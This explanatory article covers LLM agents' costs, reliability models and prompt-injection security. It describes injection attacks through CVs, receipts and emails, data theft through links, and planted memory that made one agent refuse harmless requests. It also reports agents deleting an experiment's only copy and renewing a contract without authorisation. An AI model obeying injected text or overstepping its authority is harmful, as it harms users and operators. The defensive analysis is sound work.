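# Autonomous actions by language model agents: costs, reliability and security exposure

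## What autonomous actions are and what they can cost

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, and providers bill by the token. On its own, a model changes nothing outside the conversation. Companies now connect models to software that edits files, sends email and moves money, and sell the result as an AI agent. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for studying how well people and models grade agents, lists customer service and programming among the most common uses. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which does harm only if someone relies on it, an agent's wrong action takes effect directly. Researchers therefore have to study what happens as operators allow agents more consequential actions, meaning actions that change something outside the conversation, especially when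 the change is hard or impossible to undo.

### From text to action

The model in an agent only writes text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file, and the model's first output is a call to the "shell" tool with a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends both the call and the file's contents to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop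 ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls, and the whole sequence of actions and observations in one run is called its trajectory.

Codex keeps no state on the model's side, so the harness resends the entire history at every step and the prompt keeps growing. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one query. When the history gets too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version.

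A tool call is only a request until code carries it out, so the harness is the natural place to check it, hold it for approval or refuse it. However, Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox, the restricted space in which commands run, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that users attach from outside have to enforce their own limits.

### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* divides systems that combine a model with tools into workflows, in which code fixes the order of the steps, and agents, in which the model's output determines what happens next. A shop could handle refund emails with a workflow: code asks the model to classify the message, looks up the order, applies the returns rule and asks the model to word the reply. The model never chooses a step. The shop would have an agent if it instead ran the same model in a loop, with the same tools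 and an instruction to resolve the complaint.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, count a system as an agent only if it has a loop. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, prefer a spectrum, on which a system is more agentic the more complex its environment, the less supervision it needs and the more the model directs its control flow. The loop is the better test for sorting systems, though many products put an agent loop inside one step of a workflow. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses "workflow" for the job itself, such as resolving a complaint, so an agent there "executes a workflow".

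Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for tasks where the number of steps can't be known in advance. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

### Autonomy and authority

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person's approval. Authority is the set of actions it may take, and the data and systems it may take them on. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, though phrases like "a powerful agent" often blur the two. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised. It has high autonomy but very little authority. An agent that has dozens of tools but asks before each step has high authority and low autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat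 autonomy as a choice the agent's developers make, and grade it by the user's role, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a second scale for what they call agency, which is close to authority. At the lowest level, an agent only reasons over text it is given. Next come safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts and pending records. At the top are changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They insist that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it, so a manager's approval of a refund doesn't make the money easier to recover. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run computer networks, divide authority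 further by separating permission to draft a change from permission to apply it.

Whether an action can be undone is a harder question than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes. R0 is for calls that only read. R1 means that someone can restore the earlier state exactly, and R2 that someone can compensate for the change, leaving a limited difference that the responsible party accepts. Their default for destructive operations inside a closed system is R3. R4 takes in anything deliberately disclosed to outsiders, along with any call the classifier does not recognise. Exact restoration needs three things at once:

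- a full record of the prior state;
- the power to write that state back without anyone else's help;
- no outside party who has seen, received or acted on the change.

A refund to a customer's card plausibly fails the second and certainly fails the third. A refund is also supposed to remedy a mistaken charge, but Waghmare and Sufi caution that a refund alone does not show that all the consequences are contained. Restoring a saved copy of a file can also do damage, because it erases whatever a colleague has written in the file since the copy was saved.

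The agent's record of its actions is far easier to repair than their effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which the harness can always restore to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which it can roll back only in part. Deleting the refund from the history removes it from the model's prompt, but the customer still has the money. Neither kind of rollback recovers the tokens and time already used.

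*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility first among five criteria for how far to automate an action, ahead of severity, urgency, the availability of an independent check and exposure to attackers, because an error that someone can reverse is only a setback. This reasoning somewhat understates the risk. Waghmare and Sufi note that an action open to compensation can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives, so they don't treat reversibility as a substitute for severity. Authority that was reasonable when granted can also stop being reasonable even if the agent doesn't change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists some ways this can happen: a system the agent depends on degrades, a security control fails, or conditions drift outside those under which anyone tested the agent.

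### One refund, four grants of power

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, includes a request from a customer who wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, the customer prefers whichever saves more, and she wants to hear both figures. The exchange would save $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle, leave the rest of the order unchanged, and tell her both figures.

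A shop could put an agent on this request with four different grants of power.

| Grant | What the agent may do | Who releases the action | What a missed mistake leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Write a reply from the customer's message | An employee sends the reply | A misleading email |
| Read | Also look up the customer's orders | An employee sends the reply | A misleading email, perhaps with private data in it |
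| Refund with approval | Also issue refunds and send replies | An employee approves each one | Money paid out, with a person's name on the decision |
| Refund unattended | The same | Nobody | Money paid out, until an audit or a complaint |

The first three grants widen the agent's authority, while the last only removes the approval step and leaves the tools and the sums at stake unchanged. A shop can also require approval for only some actions. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it reads or writes data, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money it involves. Large refunds would then go to a person for approval until the shop has more confidence in the agent.

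Six quantities change across these grants. The first is *correctness*. For a draft, it means that the text is accurate and answers the question. Once the agent can issue refunds, it mostly means that the shop's records are right. Yao and colleagues score a run 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the replies contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. They concede that a bad run can pass. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy but still leaves the database correct.

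The agent's loop causes *delay* because each model query waits for the previous tool to finish. A draft takes one query, but settling the bottle request properly takes several, since the agent must find the order, price the alternatives, ask the customer and only then act. Requiring approval adds the time until an employee gets to it. That wait is annoying for a refund, but it could defeat the purpose of blocking a stolen card. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the general point that approving each action is no longer an option when the time available is shorter than a competent person needs for review.

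The first cost in *money* is the bill for tokens. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the fixed cost of designing an agent from the variable cost of each run, which depends on the number of input and output tokens. They note that the developers of SWE-Agent, an early programming agent, capped each run at $4, enough at the time for hundreds of thousands of tokens. The token bill doesn't include the employee's wages for approving refunds or the refunds that should not have been issued.

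The fourth quantity, *nondeterminism*, is different behaviour on repeated runs of the same task. A model produces a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero is meant to remove the randomness, but Kapoor and colleagues note that outputs vary even then. In a draft, the variation might change the greeting, but an agent that can issue refunds might answer the same request by returning the bottle on Monday and exchanging the chair on Tuesday.

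Two measures capture this, and they pull in opposite directions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds; pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k do. If c of n recorded runs of a task succeeded, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a; a benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Take an agent that gets the bottle request right in 8 runs out of 10. For k = 2, pass@k is 44/45, about 98%, and pass^k is 28/45, about 62%. The higher figure is the relevant one for a programmer who can run the agent twice, test both results and discard the failure. A shop cannot discard a refund it has paid, so the lower one matters more there.

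*Validation burden* is the human and machine work needed to establish that an agent's action is acceptable. Reading a draft for tone takes seconds, but to approve the bottle's return responsibly, an employee has to open the order, know the one-return rule and work out the saving on the exchange. That is much of the job the agent was supposed to take over. If the approval step is removed, that work is either left undone or done by an auditor after the money has been paid out.

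The last is *security exposure*. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or an email. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls it agent hijacking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening system to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the system. In the shop, the hidden text could be in a scanned receipt. A customer who types "refund me $1,000" into the chat is attempting the direct version. David C puts the possible damage at the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools, so the same receipt that spoils a draft under the first grant could move money under the fourth. The usual measure is attack success rate, the share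 of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants.

An agent does have one advantage over a model that only writes, which is that it gets *environmental feedback*, information that comes back from the world after an action, such as a test result, an error message or a database record. Anthropic considers such "ground truth" crucial at every step. If the agent tries to send the refund to a card that is not on the customer's profile, the τ-bench database returns "Error: payment not found", and the model can try again with another payment method. But the database checks only some of the shop's rules. A return that the customer never confirmed goes through without an error, so the agent gets no sign of the mistake. In programming, errors surface quickly and software can check the output, but Reid and colleagues call it something of an exception among the fields where people use agents.

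### The tests and the evidence

Four test suites recur in the research. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent real faults reported in public software projects and runs the projects' tests on its repairs. τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with a customer played by a language model. Its successor adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes. GAIA consists of research questions that require searching the web and reading files, each with a short answer that a program can check. OSWorld has the agent operate a computer through its ordinary applications.

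Such tests are controlled experiments, which are good for isolating the effect of one change on tasks that can be scored. Formal models derive what follows from assumptions, such as every step failing independently with the same probability, and are only as good as those assumptions. Attack tests can prove that a vulnerability exists, but a low success rate covers only the attacks that were tried. Researchers have to study people checking agents' work to learn whether an approving employee would catch the wrong refund. Usage records show what operators actually let agents do, including what share of tool calls can't be reversed, but they seldom show whether the result was right. Incident reports establish that a particular harm can happen outside the laboratory, but they can't give a rate without a count of the runs that went well.

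## Formal models of error, cost and delay over many steps

### Errors that multiply

Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single wrong step makes the task fail. The chance of completing the task is then p^n. An agent with p = 0.99 completes 10 steps without error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Its chance of success falls below 50% at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure and treats the formula only as a baseline.

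Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for task length. The longest task an agent can finish with success rate s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a single-step test, but it lengthens the task an agent can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693. A shop that issues refunds needs a higher success rate than that. To finish 100 steps 90% of the time, an agent can make only about one error in every 950 steps.

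### Adding recovery

Agents see the results of their actions, so they can sometimes repair an error before it ruins the task. If each step is correct with probability p and the agent detects and repairs a share r of its errors, each step leaves an unrepaired error with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.8, this probability is 0.002, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 0.998^100, or about 82%.

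This assumes that every kind of error is equally repairable. If 5 of the 100 steps are irreversible payments, r is zero for those steps however quickly the agent notices an error, and the figure drops to 79%.

The 80% recovery rate is also optimistic for some models. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from 18.74% of its wrong steps on the successor to τ-bench and another test of tool use. With that value for r, the 82% becomes 44%. Recovery also depends on the setting. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories and found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. Programming agents did so far more often than agents operating a computer through a terminal.

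An error can become permanent before it is repaired. Wang and colleagues model this with three states, which are clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no recovery, only about one run in ten avoids permanent failure over 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about six in ten avoid it. Recovery helps only if it comes before permanent failure, which it does five times out of six at these rates.

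Agents can fail to correct an error even when they have evidence against it. Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

### The half-life model

Counting steps is awkward, since one agent may need ten commands where another needs fifty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task instead by how long a person takes to do it. He supposes that every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, given success so far. This is a constant hazard rate, the rule that radioactive atoms follow, and it gives

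S(t) = 2^(−t/T50),

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, and T50 is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's.

The data came from METR, which tests AI systems and had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes. Ord's model predicts that it would reach 80% success on tasks of about 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. In the model, the task length for 99% success is about a seventieth of the half-life, which is under a minute for this agent. For 99.9% success it is about a seven-hundredth, or five seconds.

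The constant-hazard model fitted other agents less well. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the task lengths for 80% success at a quarter to a sixth of those for 50% success, where a constant hazard predicts about a third. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. The Weibull, a more flexible curve, has a shape parameter k that equals 1 when the hazard is constant and is below 1 when the hazard falls during a task. The fitted values were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, an agent with a one-hour half-life reaches 99% success only on tasks of about three seconds. METR's curve fits the data about equally well but gives a 99% length some twenty times longer, so Ord calls the lengths for 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

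A falling hazard curve also doesn't show that agents get safer as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with p = 0.999 at every step, and half are hard, with p = 0.9. Across both kinds, the agent completes 67% of 10-step tasks. Raising that rate to the tenth power predicts 2% success at 100 steps, but the actual rate is 45%, because hard tasks tend to fail early and nearly all the remaining ones are easy. The hazard across all tasks therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within each task. More generally, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a success-by-length curve of the usual shapes cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

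### Errors that depend on one another

Consecutive errors often have a common cause. In Rahman and colleagues' programming trajectories, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If errors depended only on those two rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. A 28-step run would then have a 43% chance of containing no errors, compared with the 25% that p^n gives for independent errors at the same 4.8% rate, because clustered errors are concentrated in fewer runs. Recovery is harder, however, since a run that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. Some of the clustering may reflect hard tasks, which produce more errors throughout.

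Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running sum as words arrived one at a time. The task needs no planning, and most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. When the experimenters planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further the more errors they planted. This happened with larger models too, but not with Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Such models still do worse on long tasks, for another reason. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of simple arithmetic in which the 24-step task was exactly the first half of the 48-step task. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.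 Most of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So p can depend on n, although the basic formula assumes it does not.

Many mistakes, however, do no harm. The rejected refund to an unknown card, for example, uses up only one step. If half of all errors are of this kind, the 100-step success rate rises from 37% to 61% without any repair. Counting every mistake as a failure therefore underestimates the success rate. But a successful outcome doesn't prove that the mistakes were harmless. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, in a run that the test scored as solved.

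*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding of errors is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It cites a simulated vending business in which most runs of capable models made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed into loops. An average success rate describes neither the profitable runs nor the collapsed ones well.

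### Why cost outgrows length

The token bill grows faster than the number of steps even if nothing goes wrong. As in the Codex loop, the harness resends the whole history with every query. If the first prompt has B tokens and each step adds a more, query number i reads B + (i − 1)a tokens. Summing over n steps gives

total input = nB + a·n(n − 1)/2.

With B = 5,000 and a = 2,000, a 50-step run uses 2.7 million input tokens and a 100-step run uses 10.4 million. The second half of the 100-step run therefore costs almost three times as much as the first. Only 203,000 of the 10.4 million tokens are distinct, because the model rereads earlier input at every step.

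Providers discount the rereading through prompt caching. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses the stored computation for that part. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached input at about a tenth of the normal rate. *Context Has a Price* (2026) writes the bill as U + cC + pO, where U, C and O are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens. If a full-price input token costs 1, a cached one costs c and each token of output costs p.

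| Steps | Input tokens read | Cost with no cache, in full-price tokens | Cost with a perfect cache, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | 0.36 million |
| 100 | 10.4 million | 10.4 million | 1.22 million |

At an assumed $3 per million full-price tokens, caching cuts the input bill for 100 steps from about $31 to under $4. Doubling the number of steps still multiplies the bill by 3.4, because caching cuts the price of repeated tokens to a tenth but their number grows quadratically. Real savings are smaller than in this ideal case. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% across three providers.

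The discount also changes how a harness should manage the history. Without a cache, a 10,000-token log file that enters the prompt after step 10 adds 900,000 input tokens over the next 90 queries. Deleting the file shortens later prompts, but any change to an earlier part of the prompt invalidates the cache from that point on. At step 100, changing one word near the top makes that query about nine times as expensive. Condensing the history can still save money if it happens rarely. If the harness could shrink the prompt back to 5,000 tokens after step 50, the run would use 5.4 million input tokens instead of 10.4 million, plus the tokens needed to produce the summary, but the agent would lose any details the summary left out.

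### Delay along the longest chain

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, model one query's delay as a fixed overhead plus the time to generate the reasoning and output tokens. The delays of sequential stages add up, while parallel stages take as long as the slowest one, so the total delay is that of the slowest chain of dependent steps.

A run of 100 tool calls, each lasting six seconds, takes ten minutes if the calls run one after another. If 60 of them are independent lookups that the harness can run in batches of six, the run shrinks to 50 stages and five minutes. That gain is uncertain because one slow lookup delays its whole batch. If each lookup has a 5% chance of stalling, a batch of six has a 26% chance of being delayed. If an employee then takes twenty minutes to approve a refund at the end, batching only reduces the total from 30 minutes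 to 25.

Yang and Zhu model delay together with reliability and cost. They assume that each stage becomes more reliable as it produces more tokens, with diminishing returns, and that stages fail independently. Given a limit on time and money, the best plan spreads output tokens so that one more token would bring the same proportional gain in reliability at every stage. Stages that improve slowly generally get more tokens. The result follows from the assumptions, but they chose the reliability curve for convenience rather than fitting it to data. Their model also charges the user only for output tokens, so it omits the cost of resending the history, which drives the cost of an agent loop.

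The predicted effect of feedback loops depends heavily on how they are modelled. Their model requires every pass through a loop to be correct, so two components that are each 95% reliable have a combined reliability of about 74% after three passes. In the recovery calculation, feedback instead raises reliability because a later step can fix an earlier one. Experiments are needed to determine whether another pass tends to fix errors or introduce them.

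### When a check pays

Let an action fail with probability f and cause a loss L when it does. Without a check the expected loss is fL. A check that costs c and catches a share q of failures leaves an expected cost of c + (1 − q)fL. The check therefore pays if

q × f × L > c.

Suppose that 2% of an agent's actions fail, and that a $3 review catches half of the failures. The review is worth its cost only when a failure would lose more than $300. For an action that could lose $200, it prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.02 × $200 = $2, which is less than the review costs. For one that could lose $20,000, it prevents an expected loss of $200.

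The catch rate, q, can change whether an action should be reviewed. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a rule under which an agent hands a decision to a person when its confidence is below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. For a $3 review and a $200 loss, the threshold is 98.5%, so under this rule an action with a 98% chance of being right should go to the reviewer. This is the opposite of the answer above because the rule leaves out errors that remain after escalation, which is equivalent to setting q = 1. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes errors that survive review and derives a condition equivalent to the one here.

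A reviewer's catch rate may also depend on how much the system sends for review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers whose reliability falls as escalations accumulate. If overload cuts the catch rate q from 0.5 to 0.1, the break-even loss rises from $300 to $1,500. Adding a review that would be worthwhile on its own can then make all the others less reliable, so the shop has to set its review rule for the whole queue. The actual catch rate has to come from studies of human checking.

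Errors that spread can justify more review than a simple comparison of harm and cost would. Under the simple rule, an operator reviews an action if its expected harm exceeds the cost of review, which means reviewing every action of a given kind or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for harm that grows as unreviewed actions build on one another. In its example, the expected harm from one action is a third of the cost of review, so the simple rule would lead to no review. With the extra term, the cheapest policy reviews about a fifth of the actions.

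The broadest of these formulas comes from Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, who treats autonomy as something an organisation pays for from three budgets: money, risk and human attention. The operator should choose the plan with the highest value of

expected value − λ × money − μ × expected failure loss − ν × human attention,

subject to fixed security and policy limits. The review rule is the special case in which two plans have the same value and differ only in whether someone checks the result. Bhati presents the formula as conceptual and leaves the weights λ, μ and ν to each organisation, so it can't tell a shop how much autonomy to allow. It does make explicit that an hour of a reviewer's time belongs in the same sum as the tokens.

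Before an operator can rely on any of these calculations, measurement has to test the assumptions behind them:

| Assumption | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Steps fail independently, at a constant rate | Whether runs are still correct at fixed checkpoints, on the same task at different lengths |
| The agent repairs a fixed share of its errors | Repair rates with and without feedback, separately for reversible and irreversible actions |
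| Each step adds the same number of tokens, and the cache works | Logs of cached, uncached and output tokens, including those from failed runs |
| A check catches a fixed share of failures | Planted errors, at different workloads |
| The checker's errors are independent of the agent's | How often both get the same case wrong |
| The operator knows the size of the loss | Incident costs, especially the rare large ones |

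## Why authority combined with untrusted text creates a security hole

In the formulas above, errors are accidental, but an attacker chooses which error to cause, aims for the action that would cause the largest loss, and tries again when an attempt fails.

The weakness arises because the prompt combines the operator's instructions, the user's request and every tool result into one sequence of tokens. The harness can label the parts, but the labels are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to give a customer's receipt less weight than the shop's rules. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values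 separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

An agent that handles other people's text will eventually read instructions from a stranger, and the model will sometimes follow them by producing a tool call. The harness treats this call like any other, because it comes from the same model in the same format. It runs the call with the user's permissions, so the stranger can use powers that nobody gave them. Training can make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, and limits on the agent's authority restrict what the resulting call can do when the model still follows them.

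### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

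Hardy traces the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which it was using. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) argues that an agent under injection re-creates this problem, because it holds the user's authority while an attacker's data steers it. The shop's agent can become unsafe in the same way when someone connects the refund tool, even if the model doesn't change.

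Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics and write debugging output only through a capability that the user supplied. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

This only partly carries over to agents. The compiler's fixed code always uses the statistics capability for statistics, but an agent's model chooses how to use each capability, and the attacker has manipulated that model. An agent with legitimate capabilities to refund two orders can still refund the wrong one. Something other than the model has to tie each capability to the task.

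### Two conditions or three?

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker could email it instructions to forward the user's password resets and then delete them. Operators can easily grant the third by accident, because an agent that can load an image from a web address, or show the user a link to click, can put stolen data in the address. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

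An attacker who wants a refund doesn't need to steal any data, however. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomes Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) for closing the gap. Under that rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
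- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. Its operator could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with nothing sensitive, or have a person check each message to a recipient who isn't already trusted.

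For the shop, the rule is stricter than it looks. A refund tool reaches a sensitive system and also changes state, so it supplies two of the properties by itself. Any agent that has the tool and reads customers' receipts has all three. Fraud therefore needs only two ingredients, a stranger's text and a tool worth misusing. Several other harms also survive when one of Meta's properties is missing:

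| The agent has | It lacks | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text and private data | A way to act or send | A false summary on which an employee acts |
| Untrusted text and a way to send | Private data and sensitive systems | Spam or abuse in the shop's name |
| Sensitive systems and a way to act | Untrusted text | The agent's own mistakes, such as a wrong refund |

Meta says the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection, but it excludes all of these from that claim. The job applicant who hides text in a CV belongs in the first row. The hidden text can influence hiring even if the screening system has no tools, provided a recruiter trusts its recommendation.

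Because the limit applies "within a session", an agent may use all three properties if it starts a new session with an empty context window in between. But many agents keep a memory across sessions. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a false rule in the long-term memory of OpenClaw, an agent that people instruct through messaging apps, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. A new session is clean only if it carries over nothing influenced by untrusted text.

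### The same trick with a larger loss

If hidden text in a scanned receipt fools the shop's model once in 100 attempts, the harm from that one mistake depends on which of the four grants the shop has chosen. It can range from a misleading email to a leak of other customers' addresses or a false payment. If an employee has to approve refunds, the agent can only request a false refund, not issue it.

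OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. Requiring approval for payments reduces that effect from a payment to a request. OpenAI also notes that approval does not undo any earlier reading of sensitive records.

Without approval, the largest possible loss from a malicious receipt is the most the refund tool will pay. If a receipt has a 1% chance of fooling the model, its expected cost is 0.01 × $200 = $2 when the tool's maximum is $200 and $200 when the maximum is $20,000, even though the model is equally easy to fool in both cases.

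A larger potential payout will attract more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 69 receipts give the attacker an even chance of at least one success. The tool therefore needs a cap on total refunds as well as on each refund, since a fooled agent may pay many small ones.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

Such caps are a form of least privilege, the old security rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to a furniture shop's customer service agent. The software should prevent the agent from accessing another customer's data during the session, whatever the model outputs. The refund tool in the running example could likewise accept only orders from the customer's own account, and refund no more than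 the purchase price, only to the card used for the purchase.

These checks run in ordinary code, so they use no tokens and add almost no delay. They block legitimate requests only when those requests exceed the limits. But they do not prevent misuse within the limits, which can happen without an attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

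Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider an agent that answers questions using a database and writes Python code to analyse the results. They argue that sandboxing this code does not make the agent less useful, though private data can still leak through the charts and answers the agent is supposed to produce.

The protection also depends on someone setting up the sandbox properly. A harness doesn't provide a sandbox by default, and Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool. OpenClaw lets users switch sandboxing off, and Deng and colleagues report that badly configured policies often let restricted sessions gain further privileges. Even a properly configured sandbox can protect the shop's servers but not its money, because a refund has to take effect outside the sandbox.

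### Withdrawing tools after an untrusted read

A monitor is trusted code that allows or denies each of an agent's tool calls. It can also remove tools once the agent has read untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) works out what this guarantees, using proofs checked by the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant. The proofs compare each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never follows untrusted text. An attack counts as a leak only if it reveals something that no input could have made the reference agent reveal.

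Suppose an assistant answers meeting requests by sending the user's calendar. An attacker gains nothing by hiding an instruction to send the calendar, because a genuine request would have worked too, but a hidden instruction to add a password reset code would leak the code if the assistant followed it.

The main theorem covers a monitor that, at the first untrusted read, permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. With this monitor, an agent leaks no more through the messages it sends than its reference does, whatever text the model treats as an instruction. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's replies. Locking the send tool after the agent has read the email is too late, even if the agent hasn't yet looked up anything secret, because its memory may already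 hold private data.

With this restriction, an agent can't reply to an email after reading it. The security proof doesn't reflect this loss because the reference agent loses the tool too, so even a monitor that refused every call would pass.

Requiring approval lets the agent keep the tool, but how well this protects the user depends on what the user approves. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and the monitor treats this as permission for the next message, whatever it contains. Hidden text can then make the agent send private data under that permission, and the monitor blocks the real reply because the approval has already been used. If the user approves the exact message instead, an injected call gets through only when it is identical to the approved one. An attacker who can time the agent's steps may still use this to learn whether a secret equals the approved reply.

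The proofs cover leaks, not fraudulent actions, but the same reasoning suggests that the shop's employee should approve a refund of $54.04 to a particular card for a particular order. If the employee approves only "a refund", the model can set the amount, card and order.

### Fixing the plan first

A designer can let the agent keep its tools but decide how it will use them before it reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They reason case by case about how much usefulness the agent loses, but don't measure it.

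| Design | What it prevents | What stays open | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list and never sees the results | Instructions in tool results reaching the model | A wrong choice from the list | Requests the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute: the model lists its tool calls in advance | New tool calls | False content in a planned call | Choosing steps in light of results |
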